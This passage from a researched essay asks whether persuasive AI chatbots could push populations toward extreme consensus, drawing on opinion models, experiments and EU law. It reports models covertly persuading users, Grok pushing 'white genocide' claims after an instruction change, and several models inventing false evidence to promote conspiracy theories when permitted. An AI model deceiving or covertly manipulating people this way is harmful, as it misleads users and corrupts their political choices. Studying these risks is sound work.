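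A cruder case occurred in May 2025, when Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues note that users had asked about topics such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI, which develops Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The episode showed that one change can alter what a chatbot tells a very large number of people at once. But such a campaign is hard to keep up, because people notice when a chatbot answers a question about baseball by talking about South Africa.

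An operator therefore has to choose between having few chances to persuade, as in the field experiment on basic income, and running a higher risk of detection. Velez and colleagues also expect open persuasion to be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away.

### Rival AI systems

In the averaging models, a competitor limits how far a one-sided AI can move a population only if the competitor also takes a position. Suppose 60% of people use an AI that argues for +1 and the other 40% use one that argues for 0. Everyone gives their own AI an influence weight of 0.1 and divides the rest equally among the whole population. Without anchoring, the average opinion settles at 0.6, with users of the first AI at 0.64 and users of the second at 0.54. But if the second AI never discusses the subject, its users are still influenced by users of the first, and everyone eventually reaches +1.

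A chatbot that gives a balanced account of a contested issue therefore counteracts one that campaigns on it, whereas one that declines to discuss the issue does not.

Competition also does little to prevent a one-sided push if all the systems lean the same way. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested came from different companies but had largely similar biases when they edited posts. A government could produce the same result by pressuring every developer at once. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that Anthropic publicised its model's political neutrality later that year, while the administration was stepping up its campaign. Pressure for neutrality would work against a one-sided push, but a government could use the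 same power to demand a slant.

Researchers at the Brookings think tank tested seven chatbots for political bias. They write that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, but they see a growing chance that language models will split along ideological lines. If they do, and people choose the AI that matches their views, the population will stay divided, as in the earlier calculation with one AI for each camp.

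### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

About half of American adults reported using chatbots in a Pew survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. About 42% of the users said they use them to search for information. This audience is large, but most of its questions have nothing to do with politics.

The best figures come from Anthropic, which can analyse conversations with its chatbot Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 250,000 conversations from a single week, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) repeated the analysis after the vote. The next table covers American conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version.

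| | One week before the campaign's final stretch | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% | not reported |

Someone who has ten conversations a week, the minimum for payment in the field experiment, has 520 a year. At the rates in the first column, about 30 of them would touch on politics, defined broadly enough to include research and questions about government services, and these would be spread over every issue in the news. Fewer than three would concern elections, and the person would ask for voting advice about once in 19 years.

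Political use rises around a vote. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* found that just over 1% of activity was election-related in the weeks before that year's presidential election. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's data, found that the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May 2026. Under its narrower definition, politics makes up about half a percent of American conversations and ranks 66th of 189 topics, and only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The 1% figure is not directly comparable with the half a percent because it also covers business use.

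Averages like these hide the cases in which an AI might matter most. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in low-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Voters know little about these, and in an earlier experiment a chatbot shifted opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure by more than 10 points. A biased AI could plausibly change the result of a close vote like this. That requires a small push at the right moment, whereas consensus at an extreme requires years of pushing on a question where people already have firm views.

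Claude's users may not be typical. The figures also count conversations rather than people, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of the political use, leaving most people with even less exposure. Grok's users may have more exposure. Its button sits beside posts they are already reading, many of them political, so X does not have to wait for a user to start a conversation about politics.

People who use AI most often may be harder to persuade. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments on conspiracy theories, frequent users of AI were more resistant to its arguments both for and against the theories, while people who trusted AI more were less resistant. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that experience with AI makes people resistant. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose after the conversation, slightly more among people whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy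 theory than among those whom it had argued out of one.

### Who would want everyone to agree?

Even a ruling elite that could persuade people cheaply might prefer a divided public. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models an elite that can pay to change public opinion. In each period, the elite must choose between two policies, and it can enact one only if at least half the public supports it. The elite's preferred policy depends on circumstances, which can change from one period to the next. The cost of persuasion rises faster than the share of the public whose opinion the elite changes.

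Suppose the policies are high and low tariffs, and the elite is equally likely to want either next year. Getting its way is worth 1 each year, and moving a share x of the public costs 10x². This year the elite wants high tariffs, and 80% of people already agree. If it does nothing now and wants low tariffs next year, it will have to move 30% of the public at a cost of 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. Since the chance of this is one half, the expected cost is 0.45.

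Now suppose the elite moves 10% of the public towards low tariffs this year, at a cost of 0.1. A majority of 70% still favours high tariffs. Next year there is again a one-in-two chance that the elite would have to move people, but only another 20%, at a cost of 0.4. The expected total cost falls to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, so the elite gains by weakening a majority that agrees with it.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model either leaves public opinion alone or moves it towards a 50–50 split, where a small push in either direction is enough to change the policy. He calls this the "polarization pull", and it gets stronger as persuasion gets cheaper. If moving people cost twice as much in the example, the elite would do best to leave the majority at 80% and give up on low tariffs. Kunievsky is concerned that AI makes such interventions affordable.

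The result changes when two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power, because an evenly split public is also easy for the rival to win over. The ruling elite may therefore prefer a majority too large to be worth the rival's effort to reverse. With two periods and a prize of 1, the cost of persuasion determines the size of that majority.

| Cost of moving a share x of the public | Majority that deters the rival |
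|---|---|
| 20x² | 72% |
| 10x² | 82% |
| 5x² | 95% |
| Less than 4x² | None |

As persuasion gets cheaper, the ruler needs a larger majority to deter the rival, until it needs almost everyone. Below a certain cost, the rival could profitably reverse even a unanimous public, so no majority is large enough to deter it. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, neither elite acted across large ranges of opinion when costs were high, while low costs led to an even split.

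Near-unanimity is thus attractive to the ruler only when the cost of persuasion is low but not very low. The policy also needs substantial support to begin with. If persuasion costs 5x² and the ruler is equally likely to want either policy, building a 95% majority is worthwhile only if at least about 63% of people already support the policy.

Several assumptions limit how far this result applies to extremes. Each person in the model is either for or against a policy, so "polarization" means an even split on one question rather than two camps at opposite ends of a scale. A public where everyone is at +0.1 counts as just as united as one where everyone is at +1. The model also assumes that the last holdouts are no harder to persuade than anyone else, which probably makes unanimity look easier to reach than it would be. Finally, it assumes that opinions stay where the elite puts them, although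 the measured effects of AI persuasion fade within weeks.

The most important assumption is that the elite's preferences change. An elite that always wanted the same policy and had no rival would have no reason to divide the public or to unite it, so it would raise support to 50% and stop. It would keep pushing until everyone reached +1 only if it valued agreement for its own sake. That might be true of a religious movement, or of a regime that regards any dissent as a threat.

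The model is best read as an argument about incentives, because Kunievsky presents no data on how elites behave. It undermines the idea that whoever controls a persuasive AI will naturally use it to make everyone agree.

### Corrections

False beliefs that an AI has created can be easy to reverse. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the AI raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the AI argued for it, then fell to 10 after the correction.

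These conditions were ideal for a correction, which came immediately, reached everyone, and addressed the exact claims each person had heard. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to find out what an AI had said in a private conversation. There is also less to correct when a campaign concerns values or when its individual claims are true.

False beliefs may also spread less readily from person to person. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though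 belief had risen by more than 20 points out of 100. In the network models, people persuaded by an AI go on to persuade others. If they keep the new belief to themselves, the AI has to reach everyone directly.

### Instructions to be accurate, and models that refuse

Another safeguard is to instruct the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, as Costello and colleagues did with the standard GPT-4o in their third experiment.

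| | No accuracy instruction | Accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when the AI argued for a theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief when the AI argued against it | -12.9 | -11.0 |
| False claims when arguing for a theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left arguments against them roughly as effective as before. The AI did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate information, and belief fell by 14 points.

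When the AI did make the case with accurate claims, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Fact-checkers would struggle with such a conversation because no single claim would be false. An accuracy rule would probably restrain a campaign on basic income or abortion even less, since both sides have plenty of true facts.

Some models refuse to mislead without a special instruction. The fourth experiment gave four leading models of the time permission to invent evidence.

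| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | -14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. So a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, but a propagandist could have used one of the other three models. Refusal protects a population only if nearly all capable models refuse, including those that anyone can download and modify.

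### Suspicion and warnings

People are harder for an AI to persuade when they think it is against their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds, some participants read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

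Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a message and by 0.86 points with the strongest message, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share of people who dropped the view completely or switched sides fell from 34% to 22%. People who had seen the message wrote more and argued back more. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong partisans and others.

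In a model without anchoring, a 28% cut in an AI's influence would only delay consensus. Uneven resistance would matter more. If an AI argued for +1 and its opponents called it partisan, the people furthest from +1 would be the most likely to believe the accusation. They would then move less while supporters moved as before, leaving the two camps further apart than they would otherwise be. Even an unfair accusation can work. In this experiment, it made an AI less effective at correcting mistaken beliefs, although the AI had been instructed to be truthful.

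A neutral warning can work at least as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand gave some participants a short text to read before they talked with an AI. It explained that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing policy and 15 other political questions, the warning cut opinion change by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable protection. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

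The text is closer to a label than a lesson, and people read it just before the conversation. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it still works a month later, or after someone has seen it a hundred times. They also caution that it may work differently for factual beliefs. The experiments on firm believers in conspiracy theories support this caution, because telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, propose more active teaching, in which people play the part of a language model in training.

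### What the law and company policies cover

European law deals with open campaigning better than with subtle bias. The two most relevant laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024 and its provisions apply in stages. Their analysis of what it covers still helps identify the gaps.

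| Rule | What it covers | What it probably leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | AI intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote | Chatbots and editing tools that shift opinions without that purpose |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for the largest models, assessing and reducing systemic risks | A slant in edited text, which may not count as a systemic risk |
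| AI Act, disclosure | Deepfakes, and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Most posts that a platform's AI has rewritten, and text that a human editor has reviewed |
| Digital Services Act | Risks to public debate and elections on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Biased editing or context, unless a court accepts that it creates such a risk |

The AI Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that secretly campaigned might fall under this ban. But a shift of a few points in users' opinions would be hard to present as significant harm to any of them, even if it changed the result of a vote.

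Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the biases they found are problematic but legal. They also doubt that the EU would enforce stricter rules, because large technology companies oppose its laws and have withdrawn from voluntary commitments, including one to fund researchers' independent access to data.

Companies' election policies concentrate on accurate information and misuse by customers. Anthropic measures political bias in its models, looks for attempts to abuse them and directs voters to reliable sources. Its April 2026 election policy also describes tests of how far the models could be misused. Requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of American conversations in the week it studied. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership that brings official information on registration, deadlines and polling places into ChatGPT. Such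 measures don't always work. McQue reported the day before the midterm elections that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

Rules for customers also don't stop a company from tilting its own product, and in both Grok cases the tilt came from instructions on the company's side. Outsiders can detect a tilt by testing a system's answers, but finding the cause is harder. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's tilt to a single line in its instructions because X had published them.

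## Do the measured effects add up to consensus at an extreme, and would that be a harm?

If the effects measured so far are typical, one persuasive conversation a month would bring a supporter of a policy close to neutral, well short of full opposition. The result depends mainly on how much of each change in opinion lasts, and much less on whether people with extreme views are harder to persuade. Consensus at an extreme is not always bad. For example, almost everyone now rejects slavery completely. A consensus does harm when it rests on error or manipulation, silences useful disagreement, or becomes too hard to reverse.

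### One persuasive conversation a month

On the scale from -1 to +1, one overt conversation about a basic income moved people by about 0.25 in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, and eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by about 0.025. If a supporter at +0.5 talked with an AI that argues for -1, one overt conversation would close about 16% of the 1.5-point gap and take the supporter to +0.26.

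Part of that change then fades. In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, which would put the supporter back at 0.40 by the next conversation. That conversation would move them to 0.18, and they would then drift back to 0.37. The net change gets smaller with each round.

Let D be the supporter's distance from +0.5 just after a conversation, once this pattern has settled. A month later 0.4D remains, and the next conversation closes 16% of the gap that is left:

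D = 0.4D + 0.16 × (1.5 - 0.4D)

This gives D = 0.36. The supporter ends up at +0.14 just after each conversation and about +0.36 just before the next, however many years the conversations continue.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every conversation closes the same share of the gap, even if the supporter has heard the arguments many times.
- Whatever fades returns the supporter to their first opinion, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.
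- The supporter agrees to a conversation every month.
- No other person or AI pushes the supporter in either direction.
- The 16% and the 40% belong together, although they come from different experiments on different issues.

The first and third are probably generous to the AI.

### Which assumption decides the result

The next table repeats the calculation with different rules for susceptibility. In every row, the first conversation moves the supporter by 0.24.

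| Susceptibility | Position after each conversation, if 40% of the change survives a month | Months to reach -0.9, if all of it survives | Months to reach -0.99, if all of it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +0.14 | 16 | 29 |
| Same shift wherever the person stands | +0.10 | 6 | 7 |
| Half-strength stubborn extremists, f(x) = 1 - x²/2 | +0.11 | 18 | 40 |
| Stubborn extremists, f(x) = 1 - x² | +0.08 | 25 | about 236 |

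With 40% retention, the supporter ends up slightly on their original side under all four rules. With full retention, they end up close to -1 under all four, although getting within 0.01 of it takes almost 20 years under the stubborn-extremist rule. Whether the supporter reaches the extreme therefore depends on retention, while susceptibility mostly affects how long it takes. With 40% retention, the supporter moves slightly further under the stubborn-extremist rule than under the others, because that rule makes people most open to persuasion in the middle of the scale, where this supporter spends their time.

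More persuasive arguments cannot make up for forgetting. Even if an AI moved the supporter all the way to -1 every month, the supporter would be back at -0.10 a month later. With the 16% effect and constant susceptibility, about 99% of each change would have to last the month for the supporter to reach -0.9.

More frequent conversations would move the supporter further. If each change in opinion fades at a steady rate that leaves 40% of it after a month, a weekly conversation would bring the supporter to about -0.25 and a daily one to about -0.80. The daily figure assumes that the three-hundredth conversation about a basic income persuades as well as the first.

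But the effect may not fade at a steady rate. If it shrank by 40% every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9. About 14% of the effect had survived, so some of the change seems to fade very slowly. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate follow-up after about four and a half months, the AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable either.

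A small lasting effect matters if the conversations continue, because it shifts the opinion to which people drift back. Suppose 14% of each change never fades and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% in total after a month. The supporter would then be at -0.06 after a year of monthly conversations, -0.66 after five years and -0.91 after ten. This is the strongest case for concern in these calculations, but the 14% is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the surviving effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect. The ten-year result also requires 120 conversations on one subject, with no counterarguments.

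Covert persuasion is much weaker. If each further eight weeks closed the same share of the gap and nothing faded, the supporter would still be at only about -0.5 after ten years. Even that may overstate the shift, because the weekly surveys showed no build-up of the effect. The 0.025 effect may already be the level at which new arguments only replace forgotten ones.

### What nobody has measured

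Researchers have not yet measured what repeated overt persuasion does over months. The closest study is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults each talked with one language model about one topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics, and health misinformation. The models had instructions to point out fallacies and keep people on the subject, but not to argue for a fixed position. Everyone talked with an AI, so there was no comparison group without one, and people reported after each session how far it had changed their views. These reports can show whether people felt less affected by the fourth conversation than by the first, but not how far an AI arguing for a fixed position would have moved them.

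The study also shows how hard it is to keep people talking. Of 2,644 who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions.

Evidence on how long changes in values last is even more limited. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found that moral judgements were still different after about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

Because people influence one another, the effects of persuasion could last longer across a population than they do in an experiment. A participant goes home to friends who have not talked with the AI and who may pull them back towards their first opinion. If an AI persuaded everyone at once, the friends would have moved too. Nobody knows how much of the fading comes from friends and how much from the person's own attachment to their first opinion. If each accounts for half, persuading everyone would raise retention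 from 40% to 70%, and the supporter would settle at -0.08 instead of +0.14. However, some people keep their new opinions to themselves, which would weaken their influence on others.

Stronger models could close more of the gap in each conversation. From their 2025 data, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues projected that a hundredfold increase in training compute would add 3.2 points out of 100. If it added as much here, the supporter would settle at about +0.05. But differences between models can be larger than that. In the separate survey experiment on a basic income, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations. If the standard deviation there was about the same as in the main experiment, one such conversation would close 37% of the gap and the supporter would settle at about -0.25, which is mild opposition.

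### What counts as extreme

In the models, an extreme is the end of the scale, and where that end lies depends on the question. Velez and colleagues used one survey item on whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough income to live on, and another on paying every adult $1,500 a month. Someone could strongly agree with the first and be neutral on the second, and would count as extreme or moderate depending on which item a researcher chose.

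People also call a position extreme when it is far from what most others think at the time. Support for abolishing slavery was once extreme in this sense and no longer is, although the position itself has hardly changed.

A third meaning is distance from the evidence, and it can conflict with both of the others. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the moon landings were faked is in the middle of a belief scale but far from the best-supported answer, which is close to one end.

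| Everyone agrees that ... | At the end of the scale? | Far from present opinion? | Far from the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| slavery is completely unacceptable | Yes | No, but it once was | Evidence alone cannot settle it |
| the sun certainly orbits the Earth | Yes | Yes, but it once was not | Yes |
| the moon landings may well have been faked | No | Yes | Yes |
| the state should pay everyone a basic income | Yes | Yes, in most countries | Partly a question of values |

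The models can predict only the first column. If a model predicts that everyone will reach +1, we can't call that outcome bad until we know what +1 stands for. Measurement can't settle questions of value, so an objection to consensus on them has to be about what people would do once they agreed or how they came to agree.

### How a consensus can do harm

The most obvious harm is that the population could agree on something false. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, distinguish false consensus, such as the old belief that the sun orbits the Earth, from harmful consensus, such as the acceptance of slavery. An AI could spread errors efficiently because listeners seem unable to filter them out. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader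 had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Errors are also harder to discover when everyone shares them than when half the population disputes them.

Manipulation is a different kind of wrong because it concerns how people reached an opinion. Philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion and coercion but disagree about its definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most accounts into three types, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One version of the first type defines manipulation as hidden influence, and the covert chatbot in the basic income experiment fits that definition. An overt conversation does not, but it can still be trickery if the AI makes false claims. Presenting true but one-sided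 facts is a borderline case.

The entry also describes Michael Klenk's proposal that people manipulate others when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals good reasons. This proposal applies well to AI systems. A company meets its definition if it has its AI write a dozen replies and send whichever one a second model predicts will be most persuasive, even if that reply is true.

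Manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target. A company that secretly steered its users towards a true belief would still have done something questionable, because it could have made its case openly. Most philosophers do not think manipulation is always unjustified. For example, an interrogator may be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) explains that elected governments derive their legitimacy from citizens' choices. If an elite has produced those choices by manipulation, they "express no independent will", in the words of the political theorist Assaf Sharon. By this reasoning, a unanimous public could give a government less authority than a narrow majority that decided for itself. Noggle also discusses the idea that politicians can release far more information than people can process and then supply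 a biased frame for interpreting it. AI persuasion could work similarly. In the comparison with human persuaders, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, many more than a listener could check.

Wide agreement can also reduce the diversity of views in a society. People who disagree look for different evidence and notice one another's mistakes, so the loss can matter even if the majority is right. An essay in Prospect about the philosopher William MacAskill's ideas argues that we should not rely entirely on our present morality being correct, and recommends a society that values moral exploration and lets different opinions compete. A consensus that people reached by reasoning would meet this standard if dissenters could still challenge it.

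### When agreement becomes hard to reverse

Qiu and colleagues model how human use of AI could produce agreement that new evidence cannot correct. Each person in their model collects private evidence about some quantity and consults an AI. The AI learns its view from all the users' beliefs and reports it back to them. Users treat this report as independent, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the loop repeats.

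The loop amplifies itself if

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Trust is the factor by which a listener scales down a source's stated certainty. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product of the number of users and the two trust values is 1. Above this threshold, confidence grows exponentially while private evidence arrives at a constant rate. Early errors therefore come to outweigh anything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

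The theorem states that the group has no chance of settling on exactly the right value, but the wrong value could be close to the right one and need not be extreme. Qiu and colleagues also note that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, so the product may not pass the threshold of 1 even with a hundred million users.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from them. On one topic, whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court, the population began in two camps, but after 200 rounds its beliefs were tightly concentrated. This is close to AI uniting a polarised population, but simulated people tend to agree more readily than real people do.

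Data on real use are more relevant, but they are less direct because they record people's messages rather than their opinions. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of concepts in messages to GPT models dropped suddenly and stayed lower after the release of some new versions, but rose in other cases. People may also have used the new versions for different tasks, which could explain the changes.

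MacAskill calls the most serious case value lock-in, which Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* defines as a future point when the values that control actions stop changing. This differs from consensus, because everyone might agree today and change their minds in a generation, or an institution might enforce one set of values while people disagree. Institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence would not need to persuade anyone, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists them among the events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely persistent effects.

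The measured effects suggest that opinions alone would do little to keep a population at an extreme. If most of a change fades within a month, a population that an AI had brought to an extreme would start to drift back as soon as the AI stopped. But this drift depends on people having a different first opinion to return to, and children who grew up during a long campaign might not have one. If they started at +0.14, where their parents had settled, the same monthly conversations would bring them to about -0.14. Reversing the change would become harder with each generation, even if no individual became more stubborn.

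### The case for some consensus

Societies need agreement on some questions. If people disagree about whether an election was honest, the losers have little reason to accept the result. A contagious disease is easier to contain when most people agree that it is contagious. On settled factual questions, a public split evenly between the true answer and a false one is no better off than a public that agrees on the true answer.

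Kunievsky gives a political version of this argument. He points out that the elite in his model could be benevolent. If conditions change faster than public opinion, a policy that would help people may lack support, and a benevolent elite would inform people until enough of them agreed. The mathematics is the same whether the elite wants to help people or enrich itself.

The conversations with AI that reduced belief in conspiracy theories moved people towards one end of a scale, mostly by using facts. If everyone had such a conversation and the effect lasted, the population would be closer to a consensus at an extreme, and most people would call that an improvement. Such persuasion would also be relatively safe if the AI argued openly and people could still hear the other side.

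So consensus at an extreme is a harm when the shared view is false or cruel, when someone brought it about by manipulation, or when it leaves no way to find and correct a mistake. We can't use the number at which opinions settle to determine whether any of these conditions holds.

### Smaller harms that need less

Several other outcomes require fewer conditions than consensus at an extreme. The sizes in the next table are rough. Those for the average opinion assume that half the population is at +0.5 and half at -0.5, and that an AI argues for -1 once a month.

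| Outcome | What it requires | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| A different result in a close vote | Conversations with a small share of voters just before the vote | A few tenths of a percentage point |
| A moved average | Regular one-sided conversations with much of the population | 0.10 to 0.24 if everyone takes part; about 0.01 if one person in twenty does |
| Hardened camps | Chatbots that agree with their users | About 3 points out of 100 after one conversation |
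| Uniform opinion near the models' own positions | Wide trust in AI systems with similar views | Unknown |
| Consensus at an extreme | One-sided persuasion of nearly everyone for years, with little fading and no effective opposition | Up to 1.5 for the supporter at +0.5 |

A changed vote is the most plausible political harm, because the effect only has to last until people vote. The overt conversation in the basic income experiment shifted a hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points among people who mostly began on the other side. Suppose 1.7% of voters, the response rate in one texting campaign, had such a conversation the day before a referendum, and half of them already agreed with the AI. The vote would shift by just under 0.2 percentage points and the margin by just under 0.4. That would reverse a result of 50.1% to 49.9%, but very few votes are so close. Velez and colleagues say that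 even an effect as small as their covert chatbot's could matter in a close election.

However, a change in people's opinions may not change how they vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people information about an issue was among the most effective ways to change their attitudes, but the least effective way to change their behaviour.

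Persuasive AI could plausibly shift average opinion, but only modestly. In the evenly divided population, if everyone talked with the AI monthly, the two camps would be at +0.14 and -0.62 just after each round. The average would have moved from 0 to -0.24, and the distance between the camps would have shrunk from 1 to 0.76. Before the next round, the average would be back at -0.10. Such a shift could give one side a lasting majority without bringing anyone to an extreme. But this estimate assumes that everyone takes part, and most people rarely talk politics with a chatbot.

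Hardened camps need no campaign at all, only chatbots that agree with their users, but the measured effect is small and works against consensus.

Uniform opinion near the models' own positions is the hardest outcome to judge. It could happen without a propagandist. A covert campaign struggles to get exposure, but millions of people would be exposed to similar models by using them for advice and editing. Language models from different companies share some biases, and the simulated oracle that everyone trusted brought a divided population together. The shared position would more often be moderate than extreme, which would make the loss of diversity easy to overlook. The evidence that real opinions are converging in this way is weak.

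Persuasive AI could also do harm regardless of where opinions end up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that it could give more influence to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. It could instead help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. But if rich and poor campaigns depended on the same few models, the suppliers could favour one side even with equal access, and the public might stay as divided as before.
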